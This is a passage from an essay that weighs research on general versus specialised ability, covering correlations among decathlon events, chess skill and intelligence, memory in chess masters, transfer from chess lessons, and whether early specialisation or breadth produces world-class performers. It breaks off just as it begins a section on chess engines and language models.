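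Finally, they compared each athlete's best event with his average over all ten and found a correlation of −0.37. They concluded that excellence at one task comes at the expense of the rest. The negative sign is surprising because the best score is part of the average, so even with ten unrelated scores, the two would correlate at about +0.54. Kenny, Sprevak and colleagues (2005), in *Determinants of success in the Olympic decathlon*, examined the 92 decathletes from five Olympic Games and reported the opposite, that success at that level required fairly high performance in every event.

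The positive correlations have held up better. Nguyen and colleagues analysed 8,668 decathlons by 1,007 athletes between 2001 and 2022. If a positive correlation means that athletes who are better at one event tend to be better at the other, all 45 correlations are positive, though some are barely above zero. The shot put and discus correlate at 0.73 and the 100 and 400 metres at 0.66, but the 100 and 1,500 metres correlate at only 0.10 and the shot put and 1,500 metres at 0.01. The average is 0.30, and the first principal component accounts for about 38 per cent of the variance. That percentage is just below the usual range for human mental tests, even though the sample includes only good decathletes.

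### How an adjustment can create a trade-off

In 2015 Walker and Caddigan challenged the methods used to find trade-offs between events. They collected the personal bests of 611 male American college athletes in all ten events. The correlations between the 45 pairs of events were again all positive, ranging from 0.2 to 0.84. Walker and Caddigan agreed that differences in athletes' overall quality could hide a trade-off, but argued that the usual ways of removing those differences give misleading results.

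Their first objection was to keeping only the top performers, a selection effect that can make a correlation negative even if there is no underlying trade-off. The figures from Nguyen and colleagues allow a rough estimate of its size. Suppose two events correlate at *r* with each other, and at *p* and *q* with the total over all ten events. If a cutoff removes a fraction *s* of the variance in the total, the correlation among the remaining athletes is

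r′ = (r − spq) / √[(1 − sp²)(1 − sq²)]

For the 100 and 1,500 metres, *r* is 0.10, *p* is 0.62 and *q* is 0.37. If totals follow a bell curve, keeping the top 133 of 600 athletes removes about three-quarters of the variance in totals, which gives a new correlation of −0.09. The cutoff alone could therefore turn a small positive correlation into a small negative one. Van Damme and colleagues found a stronger negative correlation, −0.21, but with 133 athletes the standard error is about 0.09, so the difference could easily be chance.

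The same problem affects a much larger study of triathletes. Calsbeek and Careau (2019), in *Survival of the Fastest*, used results from about 110,000 people in 86 Ironman races, each a 3.8 km swim, a 180 km cycle ride and a marathon. Overall, people who were fast at one discipline tended to be fast at the others. Calsbeek and Careau then sorted the athletes into one-hour bands by finishing time. Within most bands, good cyclists were worse runners, and the pattern was stronger in the slower bands and absent in the fastest. They concluded that only the most elite triathletes escape the trade-off.

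But everyone in the band from 12 to 13 hours has nearly the same total time, so someone who spends an extra half-hour on the bicycle must usually have saved time elsewhere. This would produce a negative correlation between disciplines even if people's abilities in them were unrelated. Slower athletes' times in each discipline probably vary more, while the band is still one hour wide, which could explain why the pattern is stronger among them.

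Walker and Caddigan's second objection was to removing the first principal component and correlating what is left, as Wilson and colleagues did with footballers in 2014. This makes the correlations too low, as an example with two events shows. If an athlete scores +2 in the sprint and +1 in the shot put, his average is +1.5, and subtracting it leaves +0.5 and −0.5. Another athlete with scores of −1 and +1 has an average of 0, which leaves −1 and +1. The two remainders are always equal and opposite, so across any group of athletes they correlate at −1. With ten equally weighted events, each athlete's remainders add up to zero, and the remainders for different events correlate at about −0.11 on average. Walker and Caddigan ran 2,500 simulations with known answers and found that the method's estimates were too low by an average of 0.11.

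Van Damme and colleagues had used a different adjustment, partial correlation, for their 45 pairs. In the same simulations, its estimates were too high by 0.10 on average, and their errors had a standard deviation of 0.22. A downward bias therefore does not explain the two negative correlations from 2002, but the method's errors vary too much for those results to be reliable.

Walker and Caddigan preferred a corrected method based on the work of the geneticist Sewell Wright, which had almost no average error in the simulations. Most of the adjusted correlations were between −0.1 and 0.1. The largest negative ones, −0.12 to −0.14, were between the 400 metres and the throws, and the correlation between the 100 and 1,500 metres was −0.07. To illustrate this, they imagined changing a middling college decathlete's body so that he ran the 1,500 metres 42.7 seconds faster, enough to put him in the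 top 2.5 per cent. His 100 metres would become 0.064 seconds slower, which at the 2014 American college championship would have moved him down an average of one and a half places in that event.

### Quality and its causes

Walker and Caddigan distrusted even these small trade-offs, because it is unclear what the adjustment removes. Some athletes do better at everything because they train harder, eat better or avoid illness. Others may have bodies that respond well to every kind of training. A biologist studying how bodies work would want to remove the first kind of difference and keep the second, but a principal component mixes the two.

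Extra weight helps a shot-putter and slows a runner, but differences in training or fitness between athletes can hide this trade-off. Two abilities can therefore be positively correlated across people even if each person has to trade one off against the other.

Walker and Caddigan also describe a simulation in which ten events seem to share a single general factor although none exists. One bodily trait has a moderate effect on the first five events, and another on the last five. A third variable, representing training, has a small effect on six of the ten. No variable affects all ten events, yet the first principal component gives them all weights of the same sign, as it would if there were a general factor.

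Suppose the bodily traits have effects of 0.6 and training has an effect of 0.3. Two events from the same half then correlate at 0.36, or at 0.45 if training affects both. Two events from different halves correlate at 0.09 if training affects both, and otherwise at zero. Because six events depend on training and each half has only five, each half must contain at least one of them. The resulting weak correlation between the halves is enough to give all ten events a positive weight. Thomson used dice to make a similar point about mental tests, but the separate causes here are ones that a sports scientist would recognise.

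Real decathlon results partly resemble the toy example. The throws correlate strongly with one another, as do the sprints, while the throws are almost uncorrelated with the 1,500 metres. But the correlations across groups are larger than in the toy example. In the data of Nguyen and colleagues, the long jump and shot put correlate at 0.33, and the hurdles and discus at 0.32. One or more common causes must connect these events.

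### Trade-offs between athletes and over a career

Researchers can separate lasting differences between athletes from good and bad days by comparing results from many competitions by the same people. Careau and Wilson (2017) did this in *Performance trade-offs and ageing in the 'world's greatest athletes'* for 1,369 elite athletes in 6,418 decathlons and heptathlons (the women's seven-event equivalent). After allowing for age, experience and wind, they found strong trade-offs between throwing, jumping and running. Athletes who were consistently better at one group of events tended to be worse at another.

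This is stronger evidence than a single competition would provide, because a lucky throw or a headwind has less influence. But all the athletes were elite, and decathletes reach that level through their total scores. An athlete with weak throws has to run or jump very well to get into such a sample. Repeated measurement does not remove that selection effect, so the size of the trade-offs in a broader population is uncertain.

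Careau and Wilson also found a trade-off between throwing and running that appears as athletes age. *Performance and Health in Combined Events* reports the same pattern, with throws improving with age while running and jumping get worse. In Nguyen and colleagues' model, shot-put distances similarly improve until late in a career, whereas 400-metre times are best in the early twenties. This trade-off is harder to attribute to who was in the sample, since it concerns changes within the same people. Still, athletes whose throwing and running both decline are more likely to retire, and those who continue may be the ones whose throws make up for slower running.

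The women's heptathlon also has at least one clear negative correlation between events before any adjustment. *Structural Analysis of Women's Heptathlon* reports correlations of 0.61 between the hurdles and 200 metres, 0.32 between the high jump and long jump, and −0.35 between the javelin and 800 metres. Heptathletes are a selected group too, so the negative correlation may partly reflect the different ways they reach a good total.

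### What "general athletic ability" can mean

"General athletic ability" is a reasonable name for what the ten events share statistically. In the samples of Van Damme and colleagues and of Walker and Caddigan, men who did better in one event also did better, on average, in each of the others. The trade-offs that Careau and Wilson found do not contradict this, because they concern the balance between groups of events among elite athletes. Someone can be better overall than most people and still be better at throwing than at running.

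The studies give much less support to the idea that general athletic ability is a single underlying trait. Training, health, muscle and body size could each affect several events, and Walker and Caddigan's simulation shows that no single cause has to affect all of them. An overall score is also a poor guide to some events. A decathlete's shot put result helps predict his discus result but is almost no help in predicting his 1,500 metres time.

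None of these studies tested single-event champions on all ten events, which would be a more direct comparison. Drouin's high jump gives a hint of what such a test might find. Lists of decathlon bests include a mark only if the athlete's total exceeds 7,000 points, so Drouin, the Olympic high jump champion, must have averaged more than 700 per event. Scoring 700 requires a 100 metres in about 11.8 seconds, a shot put of 13.5 metres or a 1,500 metres in 4:37, all far beyond most people. But his result proves little about other champions, because the lists would omit specialists who tried a decathlon and did badly.

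## Chess masters and intelligence tests

Psychologists have tested chess players on abilities outside chess, a comparison that is missing from athletics. Chess players do somewhat better than other people on intelligence tests, and stronger players do somewhat better than weaker ones. Among experienced adults, though, test scores hardly predict who is stronger. Researchers disagree about whether this is because practice comes to matter more than general ability or because few people of low ability reach that level.

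### What a rating measures

Most studies of adult players measure skill by Elo rating, a system that the international chess federation has used since 1971. Ratings predict results. If one player's rating is *d* points higher than another's, that player's expected score per game is

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. A lead of 200 points gives an expected score of 0.76, and a lead of 400 gives 0.91. After each game, both ratings move according to how surprising the result was:

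new rating = old rating + K × (actual score − expected score)

If K is 20, beating someone with a rating 200 points higher earns 15 points, and beating someone 200 points lower earns 5.

Beginners have chess ratings of about 1,000, average club players 1,600, experts more than 2,000 and grandmasters at least 2,500, according to the statistician Wiesend (2022) in *Do Chess Players and Scientists Need Intelligence?* A grandmaster rated 2,500 should drop only about one point in 180 games against an average club player. Magnus Carlsen reached the highest rating of any human, 2,882, in May 2014, according to ChessBase's *Recent scientific research on chess skill and its development*.

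A gap of 200 rating points means the same thing everywhere on the scale, unlike a gap in decathlon points. But a rating only compares players with one another, so if everyone improved equally, nobody's rating would change.

### How far skill and ability go together

Burgoyne, Sala and colleagues (2016) sifted 2,287 articles for their meta-analysis, *The relationship between cognitive ability and chess skill*, and pooled the results of the 19 usable studies, which had 1,779 participants. The last column of the table gives the range of values that the data reasonably support.

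| | Correlation with chess skill | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| **Ability, all players** | | |
| Fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems) | 0.24 | 0.18 to 0.30 |
| Short-term memory | 0.25 | 0.13 to 0.37 |
| Processing speed | 0.24 | 0.08 to 0.39 |
| Acquired knowledge, such as vocabulary | 0.22 | 0.11 to 0.32 |
| Average of these four | 0.24 | 0.19 to 0.28 |
| Full IQ test | 0.10 | −0.19 to 0.38 |
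| **Fluid reasoning, by group** | | |
| Youths | 0.32 | 0.25 to 0.38 |
| Adults | 0.11 | −0.01 to 0.22 |
| Players without a ranking | 0.32 | 0.27 to 0.38 |
| Ranked players | 0.14 | 0.02 to 0.25 |
| Average rating below 2,000 | 0.10 | −0.04 to 0.23 |
| Average rating of 2,000 or more | −0.10 | −0.34 to 0.14 |

A correlation of 0.24 means that ability accounts for about 6 per cent of the variance in chess skill. The low average for full IQ tests comes from only six results, including a correlation of −0.51 in a small group of elite child players. Without that group, the average rises to 0.24, close to the averages for the other abilities.

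Although chess is a spatial game, visual and spatial tests had the weakest correlation with chess skill, at 0.13. The correlation was 0.19 for verbal tests and 0.35 for numerical tests.

A separate meta-analysis, *Checking the “Academic Selection” argument* (Sala, Burgoyne and colleagues, 2017), compared chess players with non-players across seven studies with 485 participants. The players scored 0.49 standard deviations higher on average, which puts the typical player above about 69 per cent of non-players. Leaving out one study, whose researchers had not checked that the two groups had similar education, reduced the gap to 0.38.

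Sala and colleagues wanted to test an argument by the psychologist Anders Ericsson, who attributed expertise mainly to deliberate practice, or effortful training designed to improve performance. Ericsson suggested that scientists and other experts score well on intelligence tests because universities use similar tests to select students. Chess clubs have no entrance examination, so admission tests cannot explain the gap in test scores between players and non-players. The gap still doesn't prove that intelligence makes people better at chess, since clever people may be more likely to enjoy the game.

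The gap is much larger on tasks that resemble chess. *Planning, Cognitive Reflection, Inter-Temporal Choice, and Risky Choice in Chess Players* (Campitelli, Labollita and Bilalić, 2025) compared 25 Argentine players, seven of them grandmasters, with 25 psychology students. One task tested planning by asking people to work out how to move balls between pegs to reach a target arrangement. The players solved 98 per cent of these problems and the students 72 per cent. Another test used questions with a tempting wrong answer. For example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball, so how much is the ball? Many people say 10 cents, but the answer is 5. The players got 69 per cent of these questions right and the students 25 per cent.

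These gaps, of 1.23 and 1.54 standard deviations, are among the largest found between players and non-players. The meta-analysis by Sala and colleagues had already included the same data, however, so the gaps do not independently support it. Motivation may also partly explain the gaps, because the players received about $12 each, whereas the students received course credit. In an earlier study with the balls and pegs, players took much longer than non-players to plan their moves. When the same researchers later imposed a time limit, the players' advantage was no longer statistically significant.

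### Why the correlation falls among strong players

Ericsson's explanation for the low correlations among adults and ranked players was that general ability helps beginners, who have little else to rely on, but skills built through practice gradually replace it. Zach Hambrick, who co-wrote both meta-analyses, described a similar possibility in Michigan State University's *Study links intelligence and chess skill* (2016). He suggested that a genius might become a skilled player fairly easily and someone of average intelligence more slowly, but that the slower learner could get round the limitation with enough practice.

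Burgoyne offered a different explanation in the same article, that nearly all strong players may be fairly bright because others have given up or never reached that level. This would be range restriction, which Burgoyne, like Kell and Wai, compared to the narrow range of heights among top basketball players. It could produce the low correlations even if ability mattered as much to grandmasters as to beginners.

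The published figures only partly support Burgoyne's version. In the five studies that used full IQ tests, players averaged 120.5, well above the general population's 100. But the standard deviation was 14.8, almost the same as the population's 15, so the players' IQs varied enough that they could have correlated with skill.

The ranked players' ratings varied less. Burgoyne and colleagues report an average standard deviation of 148 points for the ranked samples, compared with a standard figure of 200. By the usual formula for range restriction, that difference would reduce a correlation of 0.32 to 0.24, which is not low enough to explain the 0.14 among ranked players. Range restriction would explain the 0.14 if the standard deviation among players in general were about 350, which is plausible because beginners are some 600 points below average club players.

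The comparison between groups has other problems. All the adults in the fluid-reasoning studies were ranked and most of the youths were not, so nobody can tell whether age or skill explains the difference. Researchers also used ratings to measure the skill of ranked players, but almost always used a written or computerised chess test for unranked players. Chess tests may correlate better than ratings with intelligence tests partly because both kinds of test consist of puzzles. Among ranked players alone, the correlation was 0.27 for youths and 0.11 for adults, a difference that was not statistically significant.

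One way to separate the two explanations is to compare slopes instead of correlations. If strong players are just the top slice of all players by rating, an extra 100 rating points should go with the same average difference in IQ among experts as among club players, even though the correlation is lower among experts. If practice replaces ability, that difference should shrink towards zero for them.

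A better test would measure the intelligence of a broad group of people before they learned chess, record how much they practised, and follow all of them for years, including those who quit. Most studies compare players of different strengths at one point in time. *Ability and Nonability Predictors of Real-World Skill Acquisition*, a study of people learning to solve the Rubik's Cube, points out that such samples leave out people who quit, and that they show how ability relates to performance but not to learning.

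Vaci, Edelsbrunner, Stern and colleagues (2019) came closest to running this test for chess in *The joint influence of intelligence and practice on skill development throughout the life span*. They followed the ratings of 90 Austrian players over their careers. With the same amount of practice, more intelligent players improved faster, reached a higher peak and held off decline better in old age. If this is right, ability makes each hour of practice more productive, so practice doesn't replace ability. Numerical intelligence mattered most. Grabner, one of the study's authors, told the University of Graz that numerically gifted players seem best able to use their strengths to calculate moves.

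Wiesend has criticised the study severely. The players took intelligence tests only once, in 2003 or 2004, although their ratings covered 1994 to 2016. They were volunteers, recruited through advertisements that offered them information about their own intelligence. Wiesend thinks this recruitment method created the correlation between numerical ability and rating, because the scores formed two clusters, around 98 and 126. But two clusters would create the correlation only if strong players with high scores had also been especially keen to volunteer, as Ericsson suspected.

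Wiesend's more serious objection is that the statistical model treated repeated ratings of one player as if they came from different people. Wiesend ran the same kind of model on 90 German players and then allowed each player a separate curve. The number of games played then made no difference to adults' ratings. But separate curves fit the ratings almost perfectly, which leaves little for practice to explain. The German data also had no intelligence scores, so the reanalysis could not test whether intelligent players gain more from practice.

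The Austrian study also measured practice by counting tournament games. *Not All Practice Is Created Equal*, which tracked 44,213 users of the website Chess.com, found that this is a poor measure. Users spent more than 90 per cent of their time playing games, but activities closer to deliberate practice were 3.61 times as efficient at raising ratings. If the more intelligent Austrian players studied more between tournaments, the model's estimate of the effect of intelligence would have included the effect of that extra studying.

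So neither explanation has clear support. The answer may also depend on the activity. Hambrick and a colleague found that working memory, the capacity to hold and manipulate information for a short time, predicted how well pianists could play unfamiliar music at sight, even among those who had practised a lot. Unlike chess players, who can prepare openings at home, sight-readers can't prepare the piece they will play.

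### What masters remember

Memory experiments show that years of practice help chess players remember positions. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot, himself a strong player, showed people a position for a few seconds and then asked them to rebuild it from memory. *A Chess-Position Memory Test (from Adriaan de Groot)* (2009) gives scores out of 22 for one position. Max Euwe, a world champion, scored 22, de Groot 21, an expert 16 and an average player 9.

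*Perception in Chess* (Chase and Simon, 1973) tested whether masters have better memories by using boards with the same numbers of pieces as game positions, but in random places. On those boards, masters did no better than weaker players. Chase and Simon concluded that masters have the same limited short-term memory as everyone else, with room for about five items, but that each item can be a familiar group of pieces, or "chunk". A master who remembers 20 pieces would therefore be remembering about five chunks of four pieces each. Familiar groups are rare on a random board, so five items would amount to little more than five pieces.

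The way people rebuild a position supports this idea. They put pieces down in bursts, and two pieces placed within two seconds of each other are much more likely to be connected, for instance because one defends the other, than two pieces with a longer pause between them. Computer simulations suggest that a master knows around 50,000 chunks. These are very specific, since players remember the mirror image of a position less well than the position itself. A familiar chunk also brings typical moves to mind, so a master can notice good moves without examining every possibility.

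Later researchers have revised the theory. Strong players keep a small advantage on random boards, probably because they recognise more of the few familiar groups that turn up by chance. Chunks of three or four pieces are also too small to explain everything that masters remember. The newer template theory, which Campitelli and colleagues describe, adds larger patterns with a fixed core and empty slots that a player can fill in quickly.

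Calculation also matters more than de Groot's work suggested. He found no difference in how far ahead players of different strengths looked, but he tested them on only one, fairly simple position. In other positions, better players looked further ahead, and in one study a grandmaster looked ahead as far as 20 moves by each side.

Pattern memory predicts skill even among near-beginners. *The cognitive difference between amateur and expert chess players* (Petrova, 2026) reports an experiment on 51 university students with six months to two years of basic training. The students saw 40 positions for five seconds each, half from real games and half random, and placed more pieces correctly for the real ones. Their accuracy on real positions accounted for 35 per cent of the variance in their estimated ratings. Working memory also correlated with skill, but it added nothing significant once the researchers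 controlled for pattern memory. Tests of planning and flexible thinking did not predict skill.

This evidence that general ability matters little from early on is weaker than it looks. University students vary less in ability than the general population does. And remembering real positions partly results from being good at chess, so it has a built-in advantage over general tests as a predictor.

The pattern theory describes what masters know but doesn't explain why some people learn it and others don't. Chase and Simon's claim that masters have ordinary short-term memories is a little too strong, since Burgoyne and colleagues found a correlation of 0.25 between short-term memory and chess skill. A study of a few players could easily miss a correlation that small. If people with better general ability learn patterns faster, ability could affect skill even though masters rely mostly on patterns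 during play.

### Does learning chess improve other abilities?

Chess could also correlate with intelligence because playing it makes people more intelligent. *Do the benefits of chess instruction transfer to academic and cognitive skills?* (Sala and Gobet, 2016) reviews 24 studies of this possibility, in which 2,788 young people learned chess and 2,433 did not. The chess groups did better afterwards by 0.34 standard deviations overall, with advantages of 0.38 in mathematics, 0.25 in literacy and 0.33 in cognitive abilities such as memory and reasoning.

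Most of these studies had only a passive control group, which means that the other children carried on as usual. Children who start something new may do better because they are excited about it or because adults expect them to improve. An active control group, which takes up a different new activity, makes it possible to separate such effects from those of chess itself. Sala and Gobet (2017), in *Does Far Transfer Exist?*, compared the two designs for three kinds of training. The figures are gains in other abilities and school subjects, in standard deviations:

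| Training | All studies | Passive control group | Active control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 0.34 | – | 0.10 (one study) |
| Music | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Working memory | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.05 |

The benefits of music and memory training almost disappear when studies use active control groups. Only one chess study had such a group, so the case against chess rested largely on analogy with music and memory training. Sala and Gobet therefore ran two school experiments with both active and passive control groups, reported in *Does chess instruction improve mathematical problem-solving ability?* (2017). In both experiments, children who learned chess did not become significantly better at mathematical problems than children who learned another board game. Sala, Aksayli and colleagues likewise report in *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* that the benefits of mental training hardly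 extend beyond the trained task and similar ones.

More recent evidence in favour of chess lessons is weak. *Chess classes and executive function skills in 5–6 years old children* (Yakushina, Chichinina and Dolgikh, 2025) compared 44 children who took chess classes with 44 who did not. The chess group had better visual and spatial working memory, which Yakushina and colleagues suggest may be due to the classes. But the result was only borderline significant (p = 0.05), and the study compared the children at a single point in time. Parents may be more likely to choose chess for children who already have good memories.

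In studies of transfer, working-memory training raised scores on other memory tasks by about 0.45 standard deviations, even compared with active control groups, but raised fluid reasoning by only 0.11, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.24. The small gain in reasoning counts somewhat against mutualism, which explains general ability by gains in one ability spreading to others. However, mutualism concerns years of childhood development, and training programmes are usually much shorter. The results fit both Thomson's theory of shared bonds and a single common cause that training doesn't change.

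### How separate chess skill is

Spearman's rule gives a rough idea of how much chess skill depends on general ability. Under this rule, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings on the general factor. If typical mental tests correlate with one another at 0.45, each has a loading of about √0.45 = 0.67. Chess skill correlates with such tests at 0.24, so its loading is about 0.24/0.67 = 0.36. The general factor would then account for 13 per cent of the variance in chess skill, compared with 45 per cent for a typical mental test. For adults, whose chess skill correlates with such tests at 0.11, it would account for only about 3 per cent.

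These figures may be too low for people in general, because nearly all the participants had chosen to play chess and many were already good at it. Even so, chess skill is much less closely related to general ability than most mental tests are. Its average correlation with these tests is slightly lower than the correlation of 0.30 between pairs of decathlon events.

According to research that Burgoyne and colleagues cite, deliberate practice accounts for a good deal of the variation in performance across many fields but leaves more than half unexplained. Starting age may explain some of the rest. In one study, chess players who began by the age of 12 had a 24 per cent chance of reaching international level, compared with 2 per cent for those who began later.

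## Early specialists and later world-class performers

Güllich and colleagues argue in a 2025 review in *Science* that an early, narrow start mainly produces the best *young* specialists. Chess players who start by the age of 12 reach international level far more often than later starters, which suggests a broader advantage. The review pooled 19 datasets on 34,839 adults who had reached the top in sport, science, classical music, chess and other professions, and compared the results with 66 studies of young people and of adults below the highest level.

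Nearly all of these top adults were specialists by their peak, so the review is about how they spent their earlier years. *Early Sport Specialization in a Pediatric Population* defines early specialisation as intensive training or competition before puberty, for more than eight months a year, by children who give up other sports to focus on one.

### How many young stars become adult stars

Of the athletes who competed internationally as juniors, 82 per cent never did so as seniors. Of those who competed internationally as seniors, 72 per cent had not done so as juniors. Güllich and colleagues combine the two figures into one measure of overlap. If P is the share of juniors who later reach the senior level (0.18), and R is the share of seniors who had reached the junior level (0.28), then

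overlap = P / (1 + P × (1 − R)/R)

The overlap between the two groups, measured as the number of people in both divided by the number in at least one, is 0.12, so nearly 90 per cent of the people belong to only one group. The overlap is about the same between the world's top ten chess players under 14 and the top ten adults, though the chess data cover only 77 juniors and 26 adults.

Early success can strongly predict adult success even when, as in the review, only 28 per cent of adult internationals were junior internationals. Suppose a country has 105,000 young athletes, of whom 1,000 reach international junior championships. Of those 1,000, 180 later compete internationally as adults, and so do 463 of the other 104,000. Former junior internationals then make up 28 per cent of the adult internationals, but each of them had an 18 per cent chance of becoming one, compared with about 0.4 per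 cent for everyone else. The odds in this example are 49 times as high for junior internationals, the same ratio that Güllich and colleagues report from seven samples with 1.8 million athletes. Most adult internationals come from outside the junior elite because about a hundred times as many athletes are outside it.

If performance at both ages follows a bell curve, the invented numbers imply a correlation of about 0.67 between junior and adult performance across all 105,000 athletes. So early performance can predict adult performance well even when nearly 90 per cent of the champions are different people.

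The overlap measure is even harder to interpret when the two groups differ in size. According to the review, children in the top 1 per cent on cognitive tests and adults in the top 5 per cent of earners are 99 per cent different people. The figure would still have been 80 per cent if every one of those children had become a top earner. Chance alone would give about 99.2 per cent, so the tests do seem to have predicted little in this case. But Güllich and colleagues acknowledge that salary in one's mid-thirties is only a proxy for professional success.

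Complete overlap is impossible in sport too. Güllich, Barth and colleagues (2023) point out in *Quantifying the Extent to Which Successful Juniors and Successful Seniors* that the field at one senior championship may include finalists and medallists from about 30 earlier junior championships, who cannot all win again. In the same study, the overlap between international juniors and the senior elite rises with the juniors' age, from about 4 per cent at roughly 14 to, by the formula above, 17 per cent at roughly 18.

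Correlations within competitive sport are much lower than 0.67. Barth, Güllich and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the Extent to Which Junior Performance Predicts Senior Performance*, combined results for 13,392 athletes and found an average correlation of 0.15. It was 0.22 for the oldest juniors and −0.05 for the youngest, who were about 12. Range restriction could explain the low correlations, since none of the athletes competed below regional level. But when Barth and colleagues checked, samples with a wider range of performance had a lower correlation than narrower ones, 0.08 against 0.18. This is the opposite of what range restriction would produce, although the difference was not statistically significant. Even the wider samples left out most children who play sport, and the studies may also have missed successful juniors who quit.

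The explanation for the youngest group is probably partly physical. Children who reach puberty early, or who were born early in their age group's year, have an advantage that later disappears or reverses. *Skill Formation, Temporary Disadvantage and Elite Education* reports that footballers born early in the year dominate youth football, while those born late, but not too late, become the superstars. The paper's explanation is that the younger children have to work harder to win a place in elite training. Coaches' choices could produce the same pattern even if the younger children worked no harder, because a smaller child who wins a place against older ones is likely to be unusually talented.

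### Slower and broader starts

Young performers who practise a single discipline more and progress faster early on tend to get better results. Güllich and colleagues found the reverse when they compared the very best adults with those just below them. Athletes who won medals or placed in the top ten internationally had started their main sport later, practised it less and taken longer to reach their first championships than athletes who were only among the best in their own country. The world-class athletes had also spent an average of nine years of childhood and adolescence practising two other sports.

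The review gives similar results for other fields. The figures below are differences between the best and the next best, in standard deviations:

| | Sport | Science | Music | Chess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More practice in other disciplines | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.39 | – |
| Slower early progress | 0.43 | 0.41 | – | 0.56 |

These differences are moderate, about as large as the gap in intelligence scores between chess players and non-players, so the best and the next best performers overlap a great deal.

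The numbers are similar, but they measure rather different things. For science, the review compares Nobel laureates with winners of other major awards, and "other disciplines" includes outside jobs and hobbies such as music and crafts. Slow progress means not having a scholarship as a student or waiting longer for a first professorship. The music result comes from 911 operas by 59 composers. An opera tended to be more successful if its composer had written fewer earlier operas in the same genre and more works across all genres. This result concerns variety during a composer's career, so it offers little evidence about whether children should learn more than one instrument.

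The chess result rests on 24 people. The 15 who ranked in the world's top three at some point between 2015 and 2024 had peak ratings that averaged 48 points higher than those of the nine who ranked fourth to tenth. At age 14, their ratings had averaged 62 points lower. If ratings at that age had a standard deviation of 150 among such players, the standard error of that difference would be about 63 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The science data are more substantial. In a comparison of 330 Nobel laureates in physics and chemistry with 1,595 nominees who never won, the laureates' work ranked lower by citations in the early years.

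Many of the world-class adults had still practised their main discipline a great deal when they were young, and many were already better than most of their peers, so the results don't mean that a little practice is enough. It is also not settled whether playing several sports holds children back at first. Thieschäfer, Schorer and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Training Age and Sport Specialization in Achieved Selection Tier*, call the effects on young athletes inconclusive.

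### Could selection produce the reversal?

Critics soon objected that the negative link between early and adult performance might be a selection effect. Michel Nivard made this argument in a preprint, and Punditokraterne's *Selektions bias* (2025) quotes Nivard as calling the negative slope among elite performers "the mechanical consequence of selection". In Nivard's account, early and adult performance are positively related in the whole population, and the relationship reverses only because the researchers look at the elite. Rutgers' *What Happens to Early Youth Sport Stars?* (2026) cites the preprint when warning parents not to conclude that early success does harm. Marginal Revolution's *How to rise to the very top?* (2025) also raised the suspicion of a selection effect, remarking that short players seem to do well in the NBA.

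However, the objection works only if early performance, and not just adult performance, affects who gets into the sample, as Nivard's simulations assume. Güllich and colleagues chose people for their adult results, and with bell-curved scores that alone would not reverse the relationship between early and adult performance. Suppose the two correlate at 0.5. Adults at +4 standard deviations would then have averaged +2 when young, and adults at +3 would have averaged +1.5. Leaving out everyone below +3 changes neither average, so the better adults would still have been better when young, on average.

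That seems plausible to me in sport at least.

A 22-year-old who competes only at national level is more likely to still have a coach, funding and a squad place if they had a brilliant junior career. Athletes of the same standard without that record have more often given up, so former junior stars would be over-represented in the national-class group.

A reversal could also arise with no such filter, if a few people improve enormously late on. Imagine 1,000 junior stars who start with one point and 9,000 other children who start with none. In both groups, 10 per cent later gain one point, 1 per cent gain two and 0.5 per cent gain three. Two points make an adult national class, and three or more make an adult world class:

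| | Junior stars | Others | Share who were junior stars |
|---|---|---|---|
| National class | 100 | 90 | 53% |
| World class | 15 | 45 | 25% |

In this example, junior stars are less common in the world-class group, yet an early lead triples a child's chance of reaching it, from 0.5 to 1.5 per cent. This result depends on huge late gains being only half as common as large ones, and it would not hold if gains followed a bell curve.

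Güllich and colleagues had answered two other statistical objections in their review: range restriction and regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme scores to be less extreme when measured again. They argued that neither could explain a negative association or predictors that change sign. This answer is reasonable, but it doesn't address Nivard's later objection, which concerns a sample that depends on both early and adult performance. *Studying the Best Can Mislead* adds that selection can make weak positive and weak negative effects look the same, and that the results depend strongly on how narrowly researchers define the elite.

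A better study would follow everyone who takes up a discipline, including those who quit, and compare children who were equally good at the same age but had practised more or less broadly. It still could not prove that breadth caused any difference in their later performance. Researchers cannot assign children to careers at random, as Fortune (2026) notes, but a football academy could draw lots to decide which players swap two weekly sessions for another sport. For now, the evidence supports the cautious conclusion in *Early sport specialization and youth athlete health* that studies have not shown that specialising early gives a general advantage, or that playing several sports is always better.

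### What early breadth might do

Güllich and colleagues offer three hypotheses about how breadth might help, if it does. The search-and-match hypothesis is that children who try more disciplines have a better chance of finding one that suits them. The enhanced-learning-capital hypothesis is that varied experience makes people better at learning. The limited-risks hypothesis is that variety protects children from burnout, overuse injuries and getting stuck in something they no longer enjoy.

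Only the learning hypothesis involves transfer. In the earlier toy model of practice, an hour spent on another task was worth some fraction of an hour on one's own. If the learning hypothesis is right, some early hours on other tasks are each worth more than an hour on one's own. That would be surprising, given how little music and memory training improved other abilities in experiments with active control groups, although those courses were much shorter than nine years of other sports. Güllich and colleagues also report that the additional disciplines need not resemble the main one, so the benefit is unlikely to come from transferring particular skills, such as ball control. This finding fits the explanations based on better matching or lower risk at least as well as the one based on better learning.

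Researchers could try to separate these explanations. If breadth helps athletes find a sport that suits them, it should do little for those who stayed with the first sport they tried. If it helps by lowering the risk of injury and burnout, the benefit should be smaller among people who had neither a serious injury nor burnout. If it makes athletes better learners, those with broader early experience should improve more per hour of later practice in their main discipline.

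Breadth could also be a sign of ability rather than a cause of success. A child who is good at every sport is likely to get invitations from teams in several sports, and may later become world class in one of them. General athletic ability would then partly explain the link between early breadth and adult success. The review cannot test this because it records how much people practised other disciplines, but not how good they were at them.

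The review is not evidence against a general factor. A general factor is inferred from correlations between performances in different disciplines at a given time, and the turnover between junior and adult champions in one discipline does not show how strong those correlations are. Scores in the ten decathlon events could correlate strongly at 14 and again at 30 even if hardly any of the best 14-year-olds were still the best at 30.

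## Chess engines and general language models

Artificial specialists are easier to study than human champions because researchers can take them apart to find the source of their skill. The clearest case is the chess engine, a program that only plays and analyses chess. The best engines are far stronger than any person. General-purpose language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, can play chess, write essays and write software, but they still play chess worse than human masters.

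### How an engine chooses a move

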